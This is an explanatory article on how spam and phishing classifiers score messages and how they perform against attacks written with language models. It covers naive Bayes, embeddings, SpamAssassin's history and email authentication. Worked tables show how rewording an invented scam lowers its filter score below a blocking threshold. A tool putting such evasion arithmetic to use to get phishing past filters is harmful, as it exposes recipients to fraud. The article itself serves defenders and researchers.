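# How Abuse Classifiers Built on Human Attacks Perform Against Model-Written Attacks

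## How an abuse classifier decides, and what changes when attacks are model-written

An abuse classifier is a program that scores a message for spam, fraud or harmful content and acts when the score passes a threshold. Email providers use them to catch junk mail and phishing, which is mail that tricks people into giving up passwords or money. Social networks and review sites use them to catch hate speech and fake reviews, and chatbot companies use them to check users' prompts and the chatbot's replies. Most learn from past attacks, and until a few years ago people wrote nearly all of those attacks.

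An attacker can now have a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write a scam from scratch or reword an old one while keeping its purpose. Both count as model-written. Legitimate users also use these models for newsletters, invoices and other everyday mail. A classifier trained on human attacks may therefore encounter unfamiliar wording in both attacks and innocent mail. Whether it then misses more attacks, flags more innocent mail or performs as before depends on how it uses wording to reach a verdict.

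### From words to a verdict

A text classifier usually turns a message into features, which are numbers that describe the text, and combines them into one score. It then compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to deliver, flag or block the message. The score and the verdict are separate outputs. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) describes a public trial of spam filters that collected a yes-or-no judgement and a "spamminess" score from every filter for each email.

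The simplest features are word counts, which record how often each word appears in a text. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tested a filter with the plainest version, in which each word's feature is 1 if the word appears in the message and 0 if it doesn't. They trained and tested the filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists, using only the 50 to 700 words that best separated the two groups.

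Their filter used naive Bayes, a method that became very popular in commercial and open-source spam filters. During training the program counts, for each word, the share of attacks that contain it and the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The ratio of the two shares measures how strongly the word points to an attack. Taking logarithms turns a long multiplication of ratios into a sum:

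score = ln( P(attack) / P(legitimate) ) + Σ ln( P(word | attack) / P(word | legitimate) )

The first term reflects how common attacks are in general, and the sum runs over the words in the message. A word equally common in both kinds of mail adds nothing. A word ten times as common in attacks adds 2.3, and a word twice as common in legitimate mail subtracts 0.7. The total is the logarithm of the odds that the message is an attack. The method is "naive" because it treats every word as independent evidence, although "account" and "password" plainly tend to turn up together. (It also comes in several versions. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* compares five. The formula above counts only the words that are present, while the filter of Androutsopoulos and colleagues also gave a weight to each absent word.)

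Suppose one message in five is an attack, so the first term is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.4. Two invented scam messages make the same request in different words. The first reads, "Urgent: we have suspended your account. Verify your password immediately." The second reads, "Please confirm your sign-in details today to restore your profile." The filter ignores very common words such as "your" and "to". The shares in the table are also invented.

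| Version | Word | Share of attacks containing it | Share of legitimate messages containing it | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | urgent | 10% | 1% | 10 | +2.3 |
| Original | suspended | 8% | 0.4% | 20 | +3.0 |
| Original | account | 30% | 10% | 3 | +1.1 |
| Original | verify | 15% | 1.5% | 10 | +2.3 |
| Original | password | 12% | 3% | 4 | +1.4 |
| Original | immediately | 8% | 2% | 4 | +1.4 |
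| Reworded | please | 40% | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Reworded | confirm | 12% | 6% | 2 | +0.7 |
| Reworded | sign-in | 3% | 1% | 3 | +1.1 |
| Reworded | details | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | +0.4 |
| Reworded | today | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Reworded | restore | 2% | 0.5% | 4 | +1.4 |
| Reworded | profile | 4% | 4% | 1 | 0 |

The original message's weights add up to 11.5, so its score is 11.5 − 1.4 = 10.1. The reworded message scores 2.9 − 1.4 = 1.5.

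Whether either message gets through depends on the threshold. Androutsopoulos and colleagues based theirs on how much worse it is to block a legitimate message than to let spam through. If it is λ times as bad, the filter should block a message only when the odds of spam exceed λ. For a filter that deletes what it blocks, they set λ = 999, which means a probability above 0.999, or a score above 6.9. The original scam scores above that threshold, so the filter deletes it. The reworded one has a probability of about 0.82 and reaches the inbox. It would also get through at λ = 9 (a score of 2.2), the value they suggested for a filter that returns blocked mail and asks the sender to send it again. Of these three settings, only λ = 1 would stop it, where both mistakes are equally bad and the threshold is a score of zero.

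Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. In the linguists' corpus, the best settings caught 83% of spam at λ = 1, 78% at λ = 9 and 63% at λ = 999. At λ = 999, one wrongly blocked message counted as much as 999 missed spam messages, more than the whole collection held, so a single such error made the filter worse than no filter. *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers* notes that users may reject a spam filter that loses even a small fraction of legitimate mail.

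A message is spam because it is blindly mass-mailed, as Androutsopoulos and colleagues pointed out, and it is phishing because the sender intends to steal. Neither is a property of the words, so text classifiers rely on the recognisable genre in which spammers and thieves have tended to write. Sometimes they rely on even weaker evidence. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, trained word-based classifiers on six public email collections and found that such a classifier could identify the collection an email came from with 97–98% accuracy. Their phishing detectors relied partly on date words, headers and other traces of the mail's source. If rewriting removes both the genre and these traces, a detector of this kind has much less evidence to use, even though the attack is the same.

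### Embeddings

Another kind of feature is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings are close together. "Verify your password" and "confirm your sign-in details" share only the word "your", but a good embedding places them near each other. A classifier can learn weights for these numbers, much as it does for words, or measure how close a new message is to known attacks.

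Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, built an embedding-based phishing detector. It converts each email into 1,536 numbers, finds the most similar phishing emails in its training set, and bases the score mainly on the similarity of the closest match and the average for the closest three. They also ran the same rule on word frequencies, with extra weight for rarer words, which gives a fairly clean comparison of the two kinds of feature. Both versions had only human-written phishing to match against, and the test attacks were model-written versions of different emails. The word-frequency version caught 27.2% of these attacks, and the embedding version caught 87.7%. On new human-written phishing, they caught 44.0% and 87.6%, so word matching was already weak on human-written attacks, and model-written wording made it weaker.

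Word counts can still catch rewritten attacks. In the same experiment, an ordinary word-frequency classifier trained on both phishing and legitimate mail caught 91.7% of the model-written attacks. Such a classifier has weights for thousands of words and word pairs, including those typical of legitimate mail, and a rewrite probably leaves enough of them in place. The thirteen-word table above shows how a rewrite can score below a threshold, but how often that happens has to be measured.

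### Counting the mistakes

A classifier can be right or wrong in two ways each. It can flag an attack (a true positive, TP) or miss one (a false negative, FN), and it can pass a legitimate message (a true negative, TN) or flag one (a false positive, FP). The usual measures all come from these four counts:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier catches: TP / (TP + FN).
- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN). Some papers report the true negative rate instead, which is one minus this.
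- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are attacks: TP / (TP + FP).
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts: (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). It is 1 for a perfect classifier and around 0 for one that guesses.

Operators commonly set the threshold according to the false positive rate they will accept. At a rate of 1%, Hakim and colleagues' detector flags an email when its score is higher than that of 99% of a sample of legitimate emails. Because this calculation uses no attacks, it does not determine recall, which is the share of attacks that score above the threshold.

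Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. Recall and the false-positive rate don't, because recall is measured only on attacks and the false-positive rate only on benign messages. The next table shows results for a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on 100,000 messages, at three different shares of attacks.

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Legitimate messages flagged | Precision | MCC |
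|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 91% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 990 | 48% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% | 0.27 |

The classifier is the same in every row, but nearly all the messages it flags in the first row are attacks, while eleven out of twelve in the last are innocent. The same problem appears in published results for an early naive Bayes filter, which Androutsopoulos and colleagues reprinted. Its precision was 100% when 88% of the test messages were spam and 92.3% when about 20% were. Its recall also differed, so the share of spam cannot have been the only difference between the two tests.

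Plain accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier gets right, is misleading in the bottom row, where a program that flags nothing scores 99.9%. For this reason, *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of model-written phishing by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports MCC alongside recall, precision and the true negative rate. A classifier earns no credit under MCC for ignoring the rare class. But MCC still changes with the share of attacks, as the last column shows, so a gap in MCC between two test sets may come from the mix of messages as well as from their wording. Nine of the ten detectors in *SoK* had a lower MCC on model-written text than on human-written text, but Chen and colleagues don't attribute that gap to authorship alone, because the datasets also differed in other ways.

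### Four changes that people run together

A claim that language models have made filters less effective could refer to any of four changes, which affect different error rates and need different fixes. The middle row of the last table can serve as an example of an ordinary day, with 99,000 legitimate messages, 1,000 attacks, 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

*Attack-text shift* is a change in the wording of attacks between training and use, while legitimate text stays the same. The reworded scam above is an example. Such a shift can change recall but not the false-positive rate, because every legitimate message keeps the same score. Recall will not necessarily fall, however. If a model tends to use phrases that already carry high weights, its versions will score higher than the human originals.

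*Legitimate-text shift* is a change in the wording of legitimate messages, which changes the false-positive rate. It can happen because ordinary users start writing with models, or because an organisation's mail differs from the public collection its supplier used to set the threshold. Classifiers that Hakim and colleagues calibrated for a 1% false-positive rate on older public mail flagged 20–23% of the legitimate mail in a newer collection. At those rates, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get roughly 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. Recall doesn't change at first, but it falls when the operator raises the threshold in response to complaints, even though the attacks are the same.

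*A rise in the number of attacks* does not directly change either rate. If attacks increase tenfold but look the same, the classifier still catches 90% of them, and precision improves. The number that get through also rises tenfold, from 100 a day to 1,000, so the people who receive them will reasonably feel that the filter has become worse. The rates can suffer indirectly because a classifier's score often incorporates the earlier share of attacks, as the first term of the naive Bayes formula does, and that share varies over time. In simulations by Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan, classifiers trained on mail with few attacks flagged too few messages when attacks were common, and lost recall. Classifiers trained on mail with many attacks kept high recall at a fixed threshold but lost much of it when the number of alerts was limited. Such limits are common because people have to read the alerts. A team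 that can check 1,000 messages a day will find at most a tenth of 10,000 daily attacks.

*Adaptation* means that the attacker changes the attack in response to what the classifier catches. Like attack-text shift, it changes recall, and the two may be impossible to tell apart on a single day. A scammer who has a model polish an email's grammar, without knowing anything about the filter, produces one shift, and retraining on the polished emails may well undo its effect on recall. An adaptive attacker responds to the retraining too. Recall on a fixed set of test messages is therefore weak evidence of recall against an adaptive attacker, whose next message depends on the filter's last verdict. Adaptation can also raise the false-positive rate indirectly, if the attacker's messages enter the training data and the classifier learns to associate ordinary words with abuse.

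| Situation | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 90% | 1% | 48% | 100 | 990 |
| Attack-text shift that cuts recall to 60% | 60% | 1% | 38% | 400 | 990 |
| Legitimate-text shift that raises false positives to 20% | 90% | 20% | 4% | 100 | 19,800 |
| Ten times as many attacks | 90% | 1% | 90% | 1,000 | 990 |

Adaptation has no row because its size depends on how many rounds of attempts the attacker makes. Language models plausibly affect all four at once: they reword attacks, reword legitimate mail, make attacks cheaper to produce and shorten the time between a blocked message and the next attempt. An experiment that compares old human-written mail with new model-written mail, and lets attacks and legitimate messages change together, will show a drop in performance but not its cause.

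### Why spotting a machine author is a different job

One proposed answer is an authorship detector, which estimates whether a model wrote a text. This would identify attackers if they used models and everyone else wrote without them. But other people now use models too, at least in the fields where their use has been estimated. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) cites estimates that at least 15.8% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, were AI-assisted, and that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, an index of medical research.

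If models wrote half of all attacks and 15% of legitimate messages, an authorship detector that never made a mistake would have a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 15% when used as an abuse classifier. On the ordinary day above, it would flag 15,350 messages, of which 500 would be attacks, for a precision of about 3%. Improving the detector could not improve these results, because it already identifies authorship perfectly.

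Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, found that a detector was much better at identifying machine-written text than at identifying falsehoods. They used the detector that came with Grover, a language model for news, and retrained it for each test. In the authorship test, it had to distinguish human-written New York Times articles from articles that another model, GPT-2, had extended. It reached 95% accuracy, even when GPT-2 had added only a single sentence, about 1% of the text. In the first test of detecting falsehoods, Grover answered questions about CNN stories, and human annotators sorted the answers into true and false to simulate an honest user and a liar using the same tool. The detector's accuracy fell to 71%, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. The 71% was partly due to false answers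 tending to be longer, and accuracy on short answers was 62%. In another test, the attackers reversed the meaning of a few statements in genuine articles by adding and removing words like "not". With two such changes per article, accuracy was 53%.

In one version of the question-answering test, humans wrote the true answers and only the liar used a model, and accuracy was 83%. It was 71% in the version where honest users had the model too. The language models in these tests are now old, and a modern classifier might be better at judging truth. But regardless of the models' age, if only attackers use models in a benchmark, a detector can raise its score by recognizing model-written text.

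For phishing, Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish between recognising that a machine wrote a message and recognising that the message is deceptive. Their measurements suggest why style is a poor guide to deception. They scored messages for combinations of persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority together with friendliness. Model-written phishing scored higher than human-written phishing, but for most combinations the increase was even larger in harmless messages, and the gap between phishing and harmless messages shrank.

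Authorship can still serve as one clue among several, and the naive Bayes formula gives its weight. If models write half of all attacks and 1% of legitimate mail, the feature "a model wrote this" has a weight of ln(0.5/0.01), or 3.9, which is more than any word in the scam above. If models write 15% of legitimate mail, the weight falls to 1.2. It reaches zero when legitimate users write with models as often as attackers do. According to Schuster and colleagues, authorship detection can also work well for catching a machine that impersonates a particular human writer.

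When used more broadly, it makes more errors on some people's writing than on others'. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) presents a new authorship detector and warns that it probably flags human technical writing more often than other human writing, because text full of specialist terms has statistical patterns similar to a model's. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) predicts that human and model writing will become harder to tell apart as people pick up the habits of the models they read, and recommends checking what a text claims instead of how it sounds. In a small test of that approach, Schuster and colleagues gave two volunteers the true and false answers from the CNN stories. The volunteer who had only the text scored 0.68 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, which was slightly below the machine's score, while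 the one who could look things up scored 0.84.

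## Spam filters against human spammers, and the signals they added beyond text

Spammers were rewording their messages to get past filters long before language models could do it. Any claim that filters now lose effectiveness faster against model-written attacks needs that period as a baseline. The evidence from it is unusually good because collectors kept the spam and programmers kept old versions of their filters, so researchers could later run the old filters on the saved spam.

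### Hand-written rules and learned weights

Paul Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described spending six months writing rules by hand to recognize spam. The first rules worked well. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection and flagged only 1.2% of the legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam was much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail.

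Graham then used a variant of naive Bayes to choose the evidence automatically. The filter learned from about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages, and scored each new message on only the fifteen words that best indicated whether it was spam. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail. Graham later told USENIX, a computing association, that the idea was not new and that the essay's contribution was a version that worked well and was easy to build.

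Those figures come from a filter trained and tested on one person's mail, which is easier than filtering mail for millions of strangers. Graham often received email about the programming language Lisp, and no spam in the collection mentioned it, so the word worked almost like a password. The filter also used headers and formatting code. The code for bright red text was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word.

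Graham did not consider the problem solved, because "spam evolves". Most earlier defences had acted like pesticides, breeding more resistant spam. Graham argued that a learning filter should last longer, because a misspelling meant to dodge a list of banned words becomes even stronger evidence of spam than the original word once the filter has seen it a few times. To beat such a filter, spammers would have to make their mail look like the recipient's ordinary mail. Graham expected them to end up sending a bland sentence and a link, which would sell very little. Spam already drew at most 15 responses per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue, so a small further drop could put many spammers out of business.

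That argument assumes that a persuasive pitch has to read like spam. Language models weaken this assumption because they can write a pitch in the style of everyday correspondence. Graham also pointed out that spammers would have to disguise their headers, which record the machines and software that handled a message, and guessed that this would be harder than disguising the text. Better writing does not help spammers disguise headers.

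### Six filters and twelve years of spam

SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, combines hand-written rules with a learning component. Each rule looks for one feature, such as a deliberate misspelling of "Viagra", and adds points to the message's score. The filter marks a message as spam if its score reaches a threshold, usually 5.0 points. SpamAssassin's developers published 25 versions between 2002 and 2010, adding rules for new tricks and dropping rules that no longer helped.

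In the 2010 conference paper *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues used those versions to measure how spam had changed. They ran six releases on 2,223,353 spam messages, which the Spam Archive had collected between 1998 and 2010 at addresses set up to attract spam. They switched off every rule that consulted a blocklist or another outside source, because they could not recover the sources' earlier contents. The remaining "content" rules covered a message's wording, headers and formatting.

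| Release | Year | Rules | Added since the previous release studied | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | 2002 | 655 | – | – |
| 2.6.4 | 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 |
| 3.0.0 | 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 |
| 3.1.0 | 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 |
| 3.2.0 | 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 |
| 3.3.0 | 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 |

The turnover was high. More than half of the 2002 rules had gone by the 2003 release.

Guerra and colleagues first calculated how many rules an average spam message matched in each year, counting only the rules that were new in each release. For five of the six releases, the number peaked around the release year and then fell. The exception was the 2009 release, which was probably too recent for spammers to have reacted to it. The rules in the 2002 release, the oldest in the study, stayed useful the longest.

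Guerra and colleagues then identified the "best" release for each message, meaning the one with the most rules that matched the message, counting all its rules. Release 3.2.0 was best for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, the year before it came out, but for less than 30% in 2007, its release year. Old kinds of spam persisted, however. In 2010, the newest release was best for 60% of the spam, release 3.2.0 for more than 15%, and still older releases for the rest. They concluded that filters face many spammers at different stages, some of whom keep using old mailing software or old tricks, and suggested combining old and new filters.

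These two analyses count how many rules the messages matched, which doesn't show how many messages the filter missed. A message that matches eight rules in one release and seven in another may be well over the threshold in both, so a release can lose first place in these counts without letting more spam through. The decline also doesn't prove that spammers were reacting to the filter. Developers write rules for tactics that are common at the time, and a tactic at its peak tends to become rarer whether or not anyone blocks it.

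A third analysis did use the threshold. Guerra and colleagues recorded which of the six releases would have flagged each message, and a clustering program then found four groups of messages with similar results. The table shows the share of each group that each release flagged.

| Group | Share of all spam | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
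| Caught from 2007 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Caught only in 2009 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Hard for every release | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

Weighted by group size, recall for the whole archive is roughly 30% for the 2002 release, 44% for 2005, 80% for 2007 and 87% for 2009. The filters would have done better in practice, because the 5.0 threshold is meant for scores that also include points from blocklists and other sources. The kind of spam in the second row became the most common around 2004, but the content rules released in 2005 caught only about a fifth of it. The 2007 rules caught practically all of it, yet it still made up almost half of all spam in 2010.

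The hardest group is less alarming than its name suggests, because most of its messages date from before 2002. Guerra and colleagues think that even earlier filters had made the tactics in these messages rare, so later developers had little reason to keep rules for them.

### Whether spam changed quickly or slowly

*Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, a 2006 paper by Calton Pu and Steve Webb, had used the same archive to follow individual tactics. It distinguished *extinction*, in which a tactic declines to zero or nearly zero during the study, from *coexistence*, in which spammers keep using a tactic even though filters can detect it.

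Their example of extinction was hiding words from filters with HTML, the formatting code of web pages and many emails. The trick spread in 2003 and then slowly declined, and Pu and Webb credited filters for the decline. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in the 2004 release, which they took as support for that explanation. But the decline had begun at the end of 2003, before that release. Other filters may have caught the trick first, or spammers may have had other reasons to drop it.

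An example of coexistence is spam with characters in the subject line that the email standard doesn't allow. Guerra and colleagues found these characters in about 1% of spam before SpamAssassin had a rule for them and about 5% afterwards. They became less common only after 2008.

Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 spam messages that South African mail servers had received between 2003 and 2007. They classed 51% of SpamAssassin's tests as extinct, close to the original 48%. They classed 31% as coexisting, compared with 13% in the original, and the rest as too irregular for either group. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, which may account for much of the difference. In both studies, about half of the tactics that SpamAssassin looked for nearly disappeared within a few years.

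The tactics that spammers abandoned were often of a different kind from those that they kept using. Subject lines in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1% after SpamAssassin began to detect them. Five of the ten coexisting tactics that Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the receiving one, and one of these rose from 2% of spam to 9%. A spammer can quickly stop writing in capitals, but one who sends through hijacked home computers probably can't easily make them look like a company's mail server.

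Terry Sullivan, who also used SpamAssassin's rules, came to a very different conclusion. In ASRG's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), written for an internet research group on spam, Sullivan reported that about 2,500 spam messages from two and a half years showed real but "*very* slow" change. Sullivan recorded which rules each message matched and used principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measurements with a few combined ones. According to Guerra and colleagues, two combined measurements kept 86% of the information. The one that held 70% did not change over time, while the one that held 16% did. On this evidence, most of the differences between spam messages were unrelated to when the spammers sent them.

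Juntunen (2004), who had supplied the spam, put the collection at around 12,000 messages, so its size is uncertain. Even at the larger figure, the collection is far smaller than the Spam Archive, and all of it came from one person.

The history of one rule gives Sullivan some support. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) traced a rule that recognised an unusual format in the lines separating the parts of an email. The rule matched 17.5% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. It was in SpamAssassin's public code from May 2004 and went out in a release that September. Its hit rate stayed about level for the first four months and declined only slowly after the release. In May 2005 it was still catching a good portion of spam. The post's author suspected that many spammers used pirated mailing software and couldn't get updates, or cared more about getting past large providers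 such as AOL. But the author had picked this rule to show that some rules last, so its history doesn't show how long a typical one does.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Sullivan measured the overall make-up of spam, which can stay much the same while particular tricks appear and disappear. Sullivan's sample also ended in 2003, and the oldest rules in Guerra and colleagues' study were the slowest to age. Spam may well have changed faster after more people began filtering it.

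### How much more spam got through

In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam measured the share of spam that a filter missed as time passed, which the other studies mostly did not. They fed several filters all 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004, in order of arrival. After each verdict, they gave the learning filters the correct label.

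SpamAssassin's hand-written rules, used alone and never updated, missed an estimated 7.7% of spam at the start and 11.4% eight months later. Their false-positive rate showed no significant change. A shift in attack text would produce this pattern, although bursts of virus mail and misdirected bounce messages also disturbed the results. The test probably understates how much the rules aged, because Cormack and Lynam used the version current in February 2004, and its developers could already have seen much of the spam from the preceding months.

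None of the learning filters got worse. The share of spam missed fell from 2.5% to 1.7% for SpamAssassin's learning component and from 7.0% to 0.2% for the learning filter DSPAM. All of them began with no training, so some of this improvement came from training on more mail, and it could hide some loss of accuracy as spam changed. They also received instant and perfectly accurate corrections, which real users don't provide. But SpamAssassin's standard configuration, which trained its learning component on its own rules' classifications without human help, also improved, from 16.1% missed to 2.7%.

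Fixed rules lost a few percentage points of recall against human spammers in eight months, and regular retraining more than made up for the loss. Separately, spam grew from about 76% to 87% of this person's mail over the same period.

### Signals that do not depend on wording

Mail providers retrained their filters and also began to judge messages by who sent them and how, signals that a spammer can't change by editing the text.

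The simplest such signal is a blocklist, a shared list of internet addresses that have sent spam. A receiving server can look up the address of the machine contacting it and refuse the connection before reading the message. Sender reputation is less absolute. The provider keeps a history for each internet address and each domain (the part of an email address after the @), and treats new mail according to how recipients responded to earlier mail. According to Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, Google's filters use characteristics of the internet address and the domain, whether bulk senders authenticate their mail, and what users do with it.

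Reputation is only useful if senders can't borrow someone else's. Email was originally easy to forge, because a sender could type any address into the "From" line. Three standards now make this harder:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the machine contacting it is on the list.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature to each message. The receiving server checks it with a key that the domain's owner has published.
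- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the address that the reader sees. An email can carry more than one sender address, so a message could pass SPF or DKIM for one domain and display another. DMARC requires the domain in the "From" line to match one that passed. It also lets the owner tell receiving servers what to do with mail that fails, including rejecting it.

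The reworded scam in the previous section scored too low for the word filter to block. If the scammer puts a bank's real address in the "From" line, the sending server won't be on the bank's list and the message won't carry the bank's signature. If the bank has asked for such mail to be rejected, the receiving server will normally refuse it, however well the scammer has written it.

If the scammer registers a domain instead, the same message can pass all three checks, because authentication shows which domain sent a message but not whether its owner is honest. The provider then has to rely on the domain's history, its sending volume and what recipients think of it, as Google's rules for large senders do. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours is permanently classed as a bulk sender, and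 mail from subdomains counts towards the total. Bulk senders must set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC and let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. They should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, which is 15 complaints per 5,000 messages. Above 0.3%, they lose access to Google's help with delivery problems until they have stayed below that rate for seven consecutive days.

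Rewriting a scam with a language model doesn't change its internet address, domain or signature. User reports are more vulnerable because they depend on people noticing that something is wrong. If a better-written scam fools more readers, fewer will report it, and the filters that learn from those reports will have less data.

All these signals are weakest against small, targeted attacks. For example, a fraudster might take over a supplier's email account and ask one customer to pay an invoice into a new bank account. The message comes from a reputable domain, passes authentication and adds almost no volume, and there may be no complaint until the money is gone. The provider has little to judge except the message itself and how it compares with earlier correspondence.

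### What mail providers report

Google says its sender rules have had a large effect. In 2022 it began requiring some form of authentication for all mail sent to Gmail addresses, and the number of unauthenticated messages users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. The bulk-sender rules followed in February 2024. Valimail, which sells authentication services, relays Google's figures for that year in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*: 65% (265 billion) fewer unauthenticated messages, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice.

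These figures measure how many senders complied, not how much spam the rules stopped. Unauthenticated mail becomes rarer when spammers give up, but also when legitimate businesses or spammers set up DKIM. Since November 2025, Google has enforced its rules more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections of mail that breaks them. Under Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* for Outlook.com, domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day have had to comply with SPF, DKIM and DMARC since May 2025.

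*Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) gives a figure that comes closer to measuring harm. It reports that Gmail users flagged 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Wen, who manages products at Google, credited the security features Gmail had introduced over the year. These included new text classifiers, so we can't tell from the figure how much the sender rules contributed. The figure also depends on users recognising scams, so it would fall if scams became more convincing.

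Providers have also kept developing text classifiers. In 2023 Google added RETVec, a small model that compares how characters look, so that spammers gain less from swapping in similar-looking ones. Google said RETVec improved spam detection by 38% and cut false positives by nearly 20%, according to TechSpot's *Gmail wants to win the war on junk mail*. A year later, Wen announced a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware that "alone blocks 20% more spam than before" and reviews 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day.

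The 20% increase is hard to interpret because Google also says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, a figure that Kumaran's post gives too. A filter that already blocks 99.9% of a given body of spam can't block 20% more of it. The increase could reflect a larger volume of spam, or a comparison with one older part of the system, but Wen doesn't say.

Microsoft uses language models to detect attacks that leave few traces other than their text. In late 2024 it announced models for Defender for Office 365 that look for business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier and often sends only text. Microsoft claimed that they detected attackers' intent with 99.995% accuracy. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish* (Cohen, 2025) described a second model, used against phishing since April 2025, and reported that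 it was blocking a million emails a day with more than 99.99% accuracy. Cohen presented this model as a response to attackers "armed with Generative AI".

High accuracy means little when attacks are rare. Cohen gives neither recall nor a false-positive rate, and doesn't separate model-written phishing from the rest. The post also says the model analyses messages "classified as phish". If that means it only checks mail that other filters have already flagged, it could be almost perfectly accurate without ever checking the phishing those filters miss.

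## Two analyses of a spammer who adapts to the filter

Two papers, from 2004 and 2005, analysed mathematically how spammers adapt to filters. In both, every edit makes a message sell less, so the spammer looks for the edit that gets the message delivered with the smallest loss of sales. Language models change how much is lost with each edit, and the same mathematics can be used to work out the effects.

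### A game in which both sides have costs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains from correct verdicts and loses from mistakes. It may also lose by measuring a feature, though it loses almost nothing for words in an email and a lot in a field like counter-terrorism. The adversary gains when an attack passes as legitimate and loses for each feature it changes in the attack. It leaves innocent messages unchanged.

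Dalvi and colleagues studied a game of three moves. The operator trains a naive Bayes filter on unaltered mail, the adversary works out the best attack on that filter, and the operator works out the best filter against that attack. Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues judged this impractical because the number of possible strategies grows very quickly with the number of words and real opponents don't play perfectly.

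For each blocked message, the adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, which Dalvi and colleagues called the "minimum cost camouflage". The adversary sends the camouflaged version if the changes cost less than delivery is worth, and otherwise sends the original. Finding this set is a form of the knapsack problem, in which the task is to choose items that reach a required total value at the lowest total price. The problem is hard in general, but rounding the scores makes it manageable.

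### The price of disguising one scam

The invented scam that began "Urgent: we have suspended your account" scored 10.1 against a threshold of 6.9, so a disguise has to lower the score by at least 3.2 points. The table lists the word changes in the scam's reworded version. The drops in score come from the word weights given earlier. The loss of persuasiveness from each change is an invented number, on a scale where delivery is worth 10.

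| Change | Drop in score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| "urgent" to "please" | 2.3 | 3 |
| "suspended" to "restore" | 1.6 | 4 |
| "account" to "profile" | 1.1 | 2 |
| "verify" to "confirm" | 1.6 | 1 |
| "password" to "sign-in details" | −0.1 | 1 |
| "immediately" to "today" | 2.1 | 2 |

No single change is enough. The lowest-cost set of changes that works is replacing "confirm" and "today", which has a total cost of 3 and lowers the score to 6.4. Replacing "urgent" lowers the score the most, but its cost is too high for that set. Replacing "password" raises the score slightly.

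At a threshold of 2.2, the scammer would need all five useful changes to get past the filter. They cost 12, which is more than delivery is worth, so the scammer sends the original and the filter blocks it. A filter can therefore block a message even when a disguise would work, if the disguise costs more than it earns. At a threshold of zero, no combination of changes in the table works.

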